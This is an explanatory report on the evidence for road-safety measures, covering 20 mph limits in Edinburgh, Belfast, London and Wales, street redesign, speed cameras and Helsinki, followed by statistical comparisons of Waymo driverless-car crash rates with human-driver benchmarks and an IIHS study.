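AEB is unlikely to explain much of the recent fall in American pedestrian deaths. If cars with AEB replaced 6% of the fleet each year, and AEB cut pedestrian deaths involving those cars by 10%, total pedestrian deaths would fall by about 0.6% a year. NHTSA estimates that pedestrian deaths fell by 8% in 2025. When the association of state highway safety offices reported the fall in the first half of that year, it noted that pedestrian AEB can improve safety but didn't directly attribute the fall to any cause, according to Axios.

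## Before-and-after studies of lower speeds and street redesign

A lower speed limit or a rebuilt junction affects every car that uses the street, including older cars without automatic braking. Researchers usually measure the effect by counting crashes before and after the change. The best studies suggest that slower streets prevent at least as many injuries as pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB), but few include enough deaths to show an effect on deaths alone.

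### How the comparison works

A simple before-and-after count of crashes cannot separate the effect of a new measure from the effects of other changes, such as safer cars, a wet winter or a pandemic. Researchers therefore also count crashes in a control area, which is similar but does not have the measure, and assume that crashes in both areas would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Kokka, Nightingale and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of 20 mph speed limits on traffic injuries in Edinburgh, UK*, compared parts of Edinburgh that adopted 20 mph (32 km/h) limits between 2016 and 2018 with similar control zones elsewhere in Scotland. Casualties (people killed or injured) fell from 1,014 to 680 a year in the Edinburgh zones and from 703 to 610 in the control zones. If casualties in the Edinburgh zones had fallen at the same rate as in the control zones, there would have been about 880 a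 year (1,014 × 610/703). The actual number was 23% lower.

Before-and-after studies overstate the benefit of a change if a city chooses sites because they have just had unusually many crashes. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions that each average two crashes a year. By chance alone, about 53 of them will have five or more crashes in a given year, with an average of 5.4. If the city installs speed cameras at those 53 junctions, crashes there will probably fall by about 63% the next year even if the cameras do nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

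In Gains and colleagues' (2005) evaluation of Britain's national safety camera programme, fatal and serious collisions fell by more than half at a sample of urban sites, but most of that fall was regression to the mean. Researchers can reduce this bias by counting collisions over several earlier years, or by averaging each site's count with the usual count at similar sites.

Drivers may also avoid a slower street, which can shift some of its crashes to the streets they use instead, so a good study includes those streets too. Laverty, Aldred and Goodman (2021) included them when studying Waltham Forest, a London borough that used bollards and planters to keep through traffic off residential streets. Injuries fell by about two-thirds on the residential streets, with no clear change on the surrounding roads.

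### Signs alone in Edinburgh and Belfast

Edinburgh introduced its new 20 mph limits with signs, publicity and enforcement, but no speed humps. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* found that average speed on 66 streets fell by only 1.34 mph (2.2 km/h; 95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.72 mph). Traffic slowed most on the streets where it had been fastest.

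Kokka and colleagues used a model by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik to predict the effect of this. If average speed changes by Δ km/h, the model multiplies the number of crashes by e^(*k*Δ), where *k* is 0.034 for injury crashes and 0.069 for fatal ones. A fall of 2.2 km/h should therefore prevent about 7% of injury crashes and 14% of fatal ones. After including a small drop in traffic, they predicted 10% fewer casualties, less than half the reduction they observed.

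Their comparison of individual streets is also a reason for caution. Casualties fell by 43% on streets that changed to 20 mph and by 33% on streets that stayed at 30 mph, but they also fell by 42% on streets that were already 20 mph. Kokka and colleagues suggest that the new limits may have calmed driving across the whole network. Quieter streets may also have been getting safer anyway. The small change in speed makes an effect nearer 10% more plausible than one of 23%. Fatal crashes fell from 5.7 to 4.7 a year, but these numbers are far too small to show whether the new limits reduced deaths.

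A 20 mph limit was less successful in Belfast. Hunter, Cleland and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*, studied 76 city-centre streets where the new limits cost about £10,000. Collisions fell from 88 in the year before the change to 75 in the third year after it. The rate ratios against three control areas were between 0.90 and 1.01, and all three confidence intervals included 1.

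Average speeds in Belfast hardly changed, so the new limit was unlikely to reduce casualties much. The study could also have missed a modest benefit because the counts were small. Pedestrian casualties fell from 31 to 25 and cyclist casualties rose from 3 to 6, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

### Zones in London and other European cities

In Britain, a 20 mph "zone" has humps, narrower roads or other physical measures that make speeding difficult, while a 20 mph "limit" relies on signs. The evidence for zones is stronger. Grundy, Steinbach and colleagues (2009) analysed London casualties from 1986 to 2006 and estimated that zones cut casualties by 42% (36% to 48%), after allowing for the general downward trend. Casualties also fell slightly on neighbouring streets, so there was no sign that the zones had moved the danger there.

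The reduction was 32% for pedestrians and 17% for cyclists. A later comparison, *Cycling injury risk in London*, found a similar difference for cyclists between 20 and 30 mph streets. Speed humps slow cars, but they don't stop drivers from turning across cyclists or opening doors into them.

Transport for London (TfL, 2025) examined more than 150 schemes that introduced 20mph limits between 1989 and 2013, comparing the three years before each with the three years after. The number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 34%. Deaths fell by 40%, from 15 to 9, while deaths on all borough roads fell by 7%, according to Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *The safety impacts of 20mph speed limit introduction on borough roads*.

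Those 24 deaths are weak evidence on their own. By a standard calculation, the true change could be anything from a 74% fall to a 37% rise. The result for serious injuries is stronger evidence, but other safety measures were under way at the same time. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the fall if boroughs started with their worst streets.

A review by NTUA, the Athens university that runs the NRSO observatory, covers 70 studies from 17 European cities. It estimates that citywide 30 km/h limits reduce crashes by 23%, serious injuries by 38% and deaths by 37% on average. By Elvik's formula, average speeds would have to fall by about 7 km/h to prevent 37% of deaths, three times the fall in Edinburgh. Rebuilding streets might slow traffic that much, but signs alone probably won't. Cities with good results may also be more likely to publish them.

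### The Welsh default limit

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit from 30 to 20 mph on street-lit roads, most of them residential or busy with pedestrians. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from 870 km to about 13,000 km. Because Wales changed most of its 30 mph roads rather than picking the most dangerous ones, regression to the mean is a minor concern.

*What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by Senedd Research, the Welsh Parliament's research service, compared Wales with England and Scotland, where local authorities set their own 20 mph limits. It counted 20 and 30 mph roads together so that it covered the same streets before and after the change.

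| Roads | Collisions | All casualties | Killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales, 20 and 30 mph | −22.5% | −23.8% | −11.0% |
| Wales, all other limits | −0.2% | +4.4% | +21.2% |
| England, 20 and 30 mph | −4.7% | −5.2% | +0.3% |
| Scotland, 20 and 30 mph | +1.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |

*Change in the four-quarter average between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, from Senedd Research.*

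Wales had 19% fewer collisions on these roads than expected from the English trend. The last column is less reliable because one Welsh police force adopted a system in 2023 that classes more injuries as serious. After adjustment for this, deaths and serious injuries fell by 17.4% on the slower roads and rose by 7.4% on the others.

The fall in collisions on Welsh 20 and 30 mph roads has lasted. The Welsh Government reports 1,469 in 2025, 2% more than in 2024 but 22% fewer than in 2022. Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, reports a bigger drop for April to June 2026, with 299 collisions, 37% fewer than in the same months of 2023. Much of this extra drop probably has another cause, because collisions on all Welsh roads fell by 19% between spring 2025 and spring 2026, long after the default limit changed.

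An effect of around 20% is plausible even though many drivers exceed the limit. In winter 2024/25, only 54% of vehicles at the monitoring sites were travelling at 24 mph or less, according to ETSC's *Wales' first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025). But collisions on these roads were already falling before 2023, and there are no official figures for traffic volume by speed limit. OSR, the UK's statistics regulator, advises scepticism about confident claims of cause. The Welsh Government (2026) says an independent evaluator will decide whether the available traffic data are good enough to use. The final evaluation is due in 2029.

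Drivers and passengers may have gained more than pedestrians and cyclists. On 20 and 30 mph roads, casualties fell most among drivers and passengers, with about 400 fewer killed or injured in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026). On all Welsh roads, pedestrian casualties fell by 5% in 2025, to 452. Cyclist casualties rose by 39%, to 303, but the 2024 figure was unusually low, and the 2025 figure was only 2% higher than in 2023.

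Deaths on all Welsh roads fell from 96 in 2022 to 84 in 2024, then rose to 91 in 2025, including 13 pedestrians. With totals this small, chance alone often moves the count by ten in either direction. Price (2026) reports in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* that Reform UK politicians nevertheless linked the 2025 rise to the 20 mph limit, and that road safety campaigners objected.

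The adjusted total of deaths and serious injuries also rose in 2025, by 9% in Wales and 4% in Great Britain as a whole. These totals cover roads of every speed limit. Roads with a 60 mph limit had more fatal and serious collisions than roads with any other limit.

Reform wants to abolish Wales's default 20 mph limit (Peters, 2026). The Welsh Government has already relaxed the policy slightly. In April 2024, it announced that councils could consider restoring 30 mph limits on selected roads, and in February 2026 the transport secretary proposed changes to some limits on trunk roads (Skates, 2026).

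### Cycle lanes, crossings and junctions

New cycle lanes attract cyclists, so injuries can rise even as each trip becomes safer. Ling, Rothman and colleagues (2020) studied protected lanes in Toronto and found that collisions between cyclists and motor vehicles roughly doubled after the city built them. But cycling had grown so much that collisions per cyclist fell by 38% (11% to 56%).

Protected lanes don't always reduce crashes and injuries. In Copenhagen, Søren Underlien Jensen (2008) found that both rose by about 10% after the city built cycle tracks, while cycling rose by about 20%. The increase was at junctions, where turning cars cross the track. A kerb protects cyclists between junctions, but it may make drivers less aware of them before turning.

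Raised crossings lift pedestrians to kerb level and work as speed humps. The US Federal Highway Administration credits them with 45% fewer pedestrian crashes. But highway authorities tend to build them where people have been hit, so regression to the mean could inflate that figure.

The same problem may affect street works near schools. The review *Healthy urban environments for children and young people* describes an American programme that added sidewalks and traffic calming on school routes. In one study, injuries to school-age pedestrians fell by 44% (17% to 65%) during school-travel hours, but the review found the evidence on the programme as a whole equivocal.

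A redesign that makes a street safer overall can make it more dangerous for some users. Roundabouts slow cars and reduce injury crashes overall, but Daniels, Nuyts and Wets (2008) found that injury crashes involving cyclists rose by 27% (0% to 61%) when Flemish authorities converted junctions to roundabouts. Drivers entering or leaving a roundabout often look for cars and miss cyclists at the edge.

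None of these studies can say much about deaths, because a single junction may go decades without one.

### Speed cameras and speed assistance

Speed cameras have some of the best evidence on deaths. Alena Høye (2014) combined earlier studies and estimated that fixed cameras cut all crashes by 20% and fatal crashes by 51%. For cameras that measure average speed between two points, the estimated reductions were 30% for all crashes and 56% for fatal and serious crashes. The larger effect on deaths is consistent with the physics, but the figures depend on how well each study accounted for regression to the mean. The estimates also apply only near the cameras and cover all road users, not pedestrians or cyclists alone.

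Speed cameras can be unpopular even where they reduce speeding. Ontario banned them in November 2025, months after researchers reported that cameras near Toronto schools had reduced the share of drivers speeding by 45%.

Intelligent speed assistance reads signs with a camera or looks up the speed limit on a digital map, then warns the driver or reduces engine power when the car exceeds the limit. The EU has required it on all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off.

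Carsten and Tate (2005) estimated that speed assistance that British drivers couldn't override would prevent 20% of injury crashes and 37% of fatal ones. This is a forecast, and the forecasts for automatic emergency braking were far too high. Speed assistance also doesn't slow drivers who are already obeying a high limit when they hit someone, which is common in American pedestrian deaths.

### Helsinki's year without a road death

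Helsinki, a city of almost 700,000 people, had no road deaths in the 12 months to July 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported. More than half of its streets had 30 km/h limits by then. The city had also narrowed streets, added speed cameras, improved walking and cycling routes and invested in public transport. Crashes still injured more than 200 people that year.

A city that averages three road deaths a year has a 5% chance of having none in a given year. Helsinki's year without a death is therefore good evidence that its true average was below about three, or roughly four deaths per million residents. The EU has about 43 per million, though that includes deaths on rural roads.

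Helsinki's 12 months without a death are weaker evidence than they seem, because people noticed them only afterwards. A city averaging four deaths a year has a 2% chance of having none in a given year, but nearly an even chance of at least one 12-month stretch without a death over a decade. So some deaths in the following year would not mean that Helsinki's policies had stopped working.

The long-term trend is more persuasive. Helsinki had about 30 road deaths a year in the late 1980s, and a fall from that to a handful can't be luck. But road deaths in Finland as a whole have fallen by about 70% since 1990, so safer cars and other national changes must explain much of the improvement. Helsinki also made many changes at once and there was no control city, so we can't tell how much the 30 km/h limits contributed. Its record does show that a sizeable city can have very few road deaths while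 people still drive ordinary cars.

### How lower speeds help automatic braking

At lower speeds, AEB can stop a car that it could otherwise only slow down. The table shows the impact speed for different warning times, assuming the car brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay.

| Time to collision when AEB responds | From 30 km/h | From 40 km/h | From 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
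| 0.8 s | 6 km/h | 21 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 1.0 s | stops | stops | 22 km/h |
| 1.2 s | stops | stops | stops |

Automatic braking also has more time to work when the car is slower. If a child steps out 10 m ahead, the car would reach the child without braking in 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h. On these assumptions, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits the child at about 36 km/h.

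Amin and colleagues conclude that AEB is not yet effective enough to protect pedestrians and cyclists at today's speed limits. They cite a 2023 proposal by Rizzi and colleagues to set limits according to what cars, roads and human bodies can cope with. The argument is sound, but crash records have not yet confirmed it. The Swedish data had too few crashes on roads with limits up to 30 km/h to measure how well AEB works there.

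The benefit also depends on how fast people actually drive. If a new sign slows a car from 50 to 48 km/h, as in Edinburgh, and the automatic braking system responds one second before impact, the car will still hit the pedestrian, but at 19 km/h instead of 22.

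## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Unlike automatic braking and lower speed limits, driverless cars remove the human driver, who may brake late or ignore the limit. Waymo has driven enough miles for researchers to compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The difference for pedestrians holds under a much stricter comparison than Waymo's own, but the evidence on cyclists is weaker. There have been too few deaths to know whether driverless cars prevent them.

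### How the comparison works

Researchers need a crash count and a mileage for the driverless fleet, and the same two numbers for human drivers.

Data on driverless car crashes come from the reports that companies file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. A company has to report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of it. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its rider-only miles, which are those driven with nobody in the driver's seat, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Its American competitors publish little or no such data, so almost everything we know about the crash rates of driverless cars comes from Waymo's cars.

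Researchers calculate human drivers' crash rates from police records and official estimates of traffic. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) gives human crash rates for the places where driverless fleets operate. Waymo compares its cars with rates of this kind, which cover passenger vehicles in the same counties and leave out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles.

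A fair comparison needs to account for where in a county the cars drive, because some streets have many more crashes than others. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 5.2. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

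It then corrects for crashes that the police never hear about, which NHTSA puts at 32% of injury crashes. The number of injury crashes expected of human drivers is

*N* = *M* × Σ *w*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) / (1 − *u*)

where *M* is the fleet's mileage and *w*ᵢ is the share of it driven in area *i*. Human drivers in that area had *c*ᵢ vehicles in police-reported injury crashes over *m*ᵢ miles, and *u* is the unreported share, 0.32. The correction raises the human rate by 47%. Waymo doesn't apply it to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are in those categories.

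The formula counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each crashed after 100. A driverless car that also crashes after 100 miles is no worse than either of them, yet it would seem twice as dangerous if compared with their combined rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

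### How mismatched counts make driverless cars look dangerous

Comparisons that ignore these differences can be very wrong. Banerjee and colleagues claimed in 2018 that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers per mile, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). They compared 42 crashes of test cars in California with national data on human drivers. California made the companies testing the cars report every crash that caused any damage, while human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage.

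The same mistake is easy to make with newer data. For *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected company crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, counted per vehicle. If these rates are compared directly, Waymo's cars crashed 83% more often. But the researchers judged that a reasonable person might have reported only about 64 of the 372 crashes to the police. Counting only those, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often.

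Many of the reports describe events that few drivers would call a crash. In one, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo estimates that both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Until 16 June 2025, the Standing General Order covered any physical contact. An amendment then set a minimum for property damage close to the one for police reports. This should make future comparisons easier, but counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because a company that reports fewer crashes may only have stopped reporting scrapes. Injury crashes are a better guide to trends, because companies have had to report them throughout.

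### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts every crash in which its car made contact with something, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% | −97% to −84% |
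| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% | −94% to −74% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | −82% | −92% to −63% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | −95% | −99% to −85% |

*From Waymo. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, and the counts in the last two rows follow from the published percentages.*

The correction for unreported crashes makes little difference to these results. Without it, the estimated number of crashes in which human drivers would have injured pedestrians falls from 93 to 63, and Waymo's seven is still 89% fewer. For cyclists, the reduction would be 80%.

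The methods have passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, analysed Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. Injury crashes were clearly less common than the human benchmark overall, and also for pedestrians and cyclists separately. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (87% to 99%). Waymo's cars did not do clearly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

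An earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has barely changed since then, while total mileage has grown 38-fold and the service has spread to new streets. Waymo (2026) also reports a statistically clear reduction in Atlanta, after 5.4 million miles there.

### Insurance claims

Insurers have their own records of who injured whom, and these don't depend on police reports or on a company's description of a crash. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*

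Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 expected. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

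People make liability claims against the driver they hold responsible, so Waymo would rarely face one when another driver hits its car from behind. The study thus comes closer to measuring the harm Waymo's cars cause than a count of all crashes does. But there were very few injury claims, the study gives no separate results for pedestrians, and Waymo was a partner in the research.

### The independent study by IIHS

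The study by Teoh and colleagues is the most useful check on Waymo's figures because the company had no part in writing it. The researchers read the written description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, and usually excluded those in which a person complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion.

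These judgements are subjective, but the researchers made them cautiously, counting 39 doubtful cases among Waymo's 64 driverless crashes. Leaving those out would raise the reduction from 68% to 88%. The judgements also match police involvement fairly well. The company reports recorded it in 68% of the crashes classed as clearly reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's driverless cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The results for pedestrians and cyclists, however, are inconclusive. The cars had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian, a rate ratio of 0.24 (confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69), and three with cyclists, a rate ratio of 1.19 (confidence interval 0.38 to 3.69).

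The ratio of 1.19 for cyclists is very weak evidence that driverless cars hit them more often than human drivers do. At the human rate, only 2.5 cyclist crashes would be expected over 50 million miles, so even zero crashes would not have been clearly different from the human rate.

### Two different pictures of human drivers

The two sources agree quite well about how often Waymo has injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, although they seem to contradict each other. At the rates in Waymo's June 2026 data, the company would have 1.3 pedestrian and 1.7 cyclist injury crashes in 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted one and three, respectively.

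The disagreement is about how often human drivers injure pedestrians and cyclists. Per mile, Waymo's benchmark rate is four times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study for pedestrians and nearly five times for cyclists. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Judging by the rates for injury crashes of all kinds, most of the remaining difference seems to come from where the human drivers were driving.

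| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | IIHS study | IIHS study, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

*The middle column divides the IIHS rate by 0.68.*

Waymo's benchmark almost matches the corrected IIHS rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city itself. Dense streets have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate. The San Francisco benchmark strongly affects the overall comparison, because the city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes Waymo expects of human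 drivers.

A harsher test is to apply the IIHS study's human rates, uncorrected, to all 271.3 million miles.

| | Waymo's injury crashes | Expected, Waymo's benchmark | Rate ratio | Expected, IIHS human rates | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.16) | 23 | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.63) |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.26) | 14 | 0.66 (0.30 to 1.25) |

*Calculated from both sources, with 95% confidence intervals.*

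This test is biased against Waymo because it doesn't adjust for how dense the streets are, and it counts every injury alleged against Waymo but only injuries reported to the police for human drivers. Even so, Waymo's cars had clearly fewer crashes with pedestrians, by 69%. The result for cyclists is no longer clear in this test. It still seems very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer cyclists than human drivers do, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on assumptions about human drivers in San Francisco.

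### Who runs into whom

Most of Waymo's remaining injury crashes involve another driver's mistake, judging by the crash descriptions. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. In 24 more, someone hit the Waymo from another direction, and half of those Waymos were standing still. Of the other six crashes, four had mixed or unclear fault, and two involved no contact with the Waymo.

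Waymo writes these descriptions itself, and its wording may influence anyone who relies on them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash descriptions from all the American operators. In 26 cases, the damage data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text.

Jang therefore used the damage data to compare how often driverless cars hit the vehicle in front with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash involves one driver who hits the vehicle in front and one who is hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind (95% confidence interval 5 to 23).

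Abrupt braking by Waymo's cars could produce the same pattern, but other drivers should then run into the back of them more often per mile than into human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that this happened 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Waymo's newer data show 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, a much smaller reduction than for other types of crash. A smaller reduction is expected because a driverless car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

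### Too few deaths to judge

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts twice and because the study leaves out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile. At the study's rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

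Waymo's cars were involved in at least two fatal crashes, compared with the six expected at human drivers' rate. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing someone in another car. That September, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit the rear of a Waymo as it pulled into a parking lot, landed in front of another car and died. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so chance can't quite be ruled out as the explanation for the lower number.

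The rule of three gives a likely upper limit on the fatal crash rate of a fleet that has had no fatal crashes. A fleet expected to have *m* fatal crashes has an e^(−*m*) chance of having none, which drops to 5% when *m* is 3. So after *N* miles without a fatal crash, the true rate is probably below 3/*N*. If Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without one, its rate would probably be below 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. After two fatal crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 and the limit rises to 2.3, slightly above the human rate.

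In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its rate was 20% lower.

Waymo has almost reached the smaller distance, though not without a death. The larger distance is for detecting a 20% improvement, and a much bigger improvement would take far fewer miles to detect. If driverless cars avoid 80% of fatal-crash involvements, about 400 million miles would give a good chance of showing it. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach 400 million in early 2027.

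Measuring the effect on pedestrian deaths will take far longer. At the national rate of about two per billion miles, human drivers would be expected to kill 0.55 pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, though this is probably too low for city streets. If pedestrians account for a third of the fatal-crash involvements in the IIHS data, similar to their share of deaths in European towns, the expected number of deaths is about two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a 14% to 58% chance of killing no pedestrians over this distance. Detecting an 80% reduction in pedestrian deaths would take between one and four billion miles.

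Waymo says it has driven too few miles to report deaths separately. Its researchers have published benchmarks to use once it has driven enough, in Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, which covers the 50 most populous American urban areas. Future counts will also include deaths in crashes that a Waymo did not start. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported.

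Until then, the best guide is the 95% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death, though it may overstate the effect on deaths alone. Roughly one in ten of these crashes is fatal among human drivers. Waymo has had only three, which should include the two known deaths. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance, but it could also arise because careful driving prevents a car's own mistakes more easily than it protects people from the mistakes of others.

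### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote most of the papers on its safety, chose the benchmarks and supplied the mileage. The crash reports are harder to manipulate, since federal law requires them and NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves crashes out. Anyone can download the crash list and the benchmark data and repeat the calculation. No outsider has audited the mileage in the same way, and the IIHS study used Waymo's figures too. But the company would have to overstate its miles 13-fold to account for the whole difference for pedestrians, which is implausible given its fleet and revenue.

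A better objection is that some driverless cars are empty, so they have nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos in driverless crashes were empty. Jang found that 14% of crashes with an empty driverless car injured someone, compared with 44% when somebody was aboard and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles.

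This has only a modest effect on the final result. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with somebody aboard, its injury crashes would rise by about 56% on Jang's figures, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 72%. Waymo says airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent. The objection hardly applies to pedestrians and cyclists, because the injured person is outside the car.

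The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that a car drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues make this point and consider comparisons with either average or careful drivers legitimate, but nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when driverless cars replace the current mix of drivers, but it is too lenient for a careful driver deciding whether to let a car take over. On Waymo's figures, a careful driver would need to injure pedestrians 13 times less often per mile than the average driver to match its cars.

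Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, instead compared its cars with human ride-hailing drivers. Its benchmark came from a University of Michigan study of 5.6 million miles driven by them, which Cruise helped to fund. These drivers work on similar streets at similar hours, but no public records cover enough of their crashes to measure serious injuries.

None of the five cities gets much snow. The human drivers in the benchmark also drove in mild weather, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how Waymo's cars would perform in snowy winters. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If that is because Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark matched by hour would make Waymo look even better.

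Waymo's figures and the IIHS study also exclude freeways, which accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied. About one in six American pedestrian deaths happens on freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives human crash rates for freeways, but Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison.

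Driverless cars can also cause a crash without touching anyone. In October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a lane of a San Francisco freeway, and two human-driven vehicles collided as one of them went round it. Waymo's comparison leaves out such crashes because police records of human crashes don't count vehicles that made no contact. The exclusion applies to both driverless and human-driven cars, but driverless cars may stop in bad places more often than human drivers do. Only two of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed involved no contact with the Waymo, so including them would barely change the totals.

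Waymo's cars can contact a person in a remote centre for help with a confusing scene. The crash counts measure the whole service, including remote staff, so they are not evidence of how the software would perform without help or if the connection failed. Researchers can't easily separate the software's performance from the remote staff's contribution, because federal crash reports don't distinguish between a person who advises the car and one who steers it.

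### Tesla, Zoox and Chinese operators

Only Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that other companies' crash rates cannot be known without their mileage. It adds that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

Tesla reported two injury crashes of its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. The company redacts nearly everything else in its reports, including the description of what happened. It has long published crash rates for cars using its driver assistance, but a human supervises those cars. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that even these rates are hard to use, because outsiders have no independent mileage data to check them against, and national averages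 cover different roads, older cars and other definitions of a crash.

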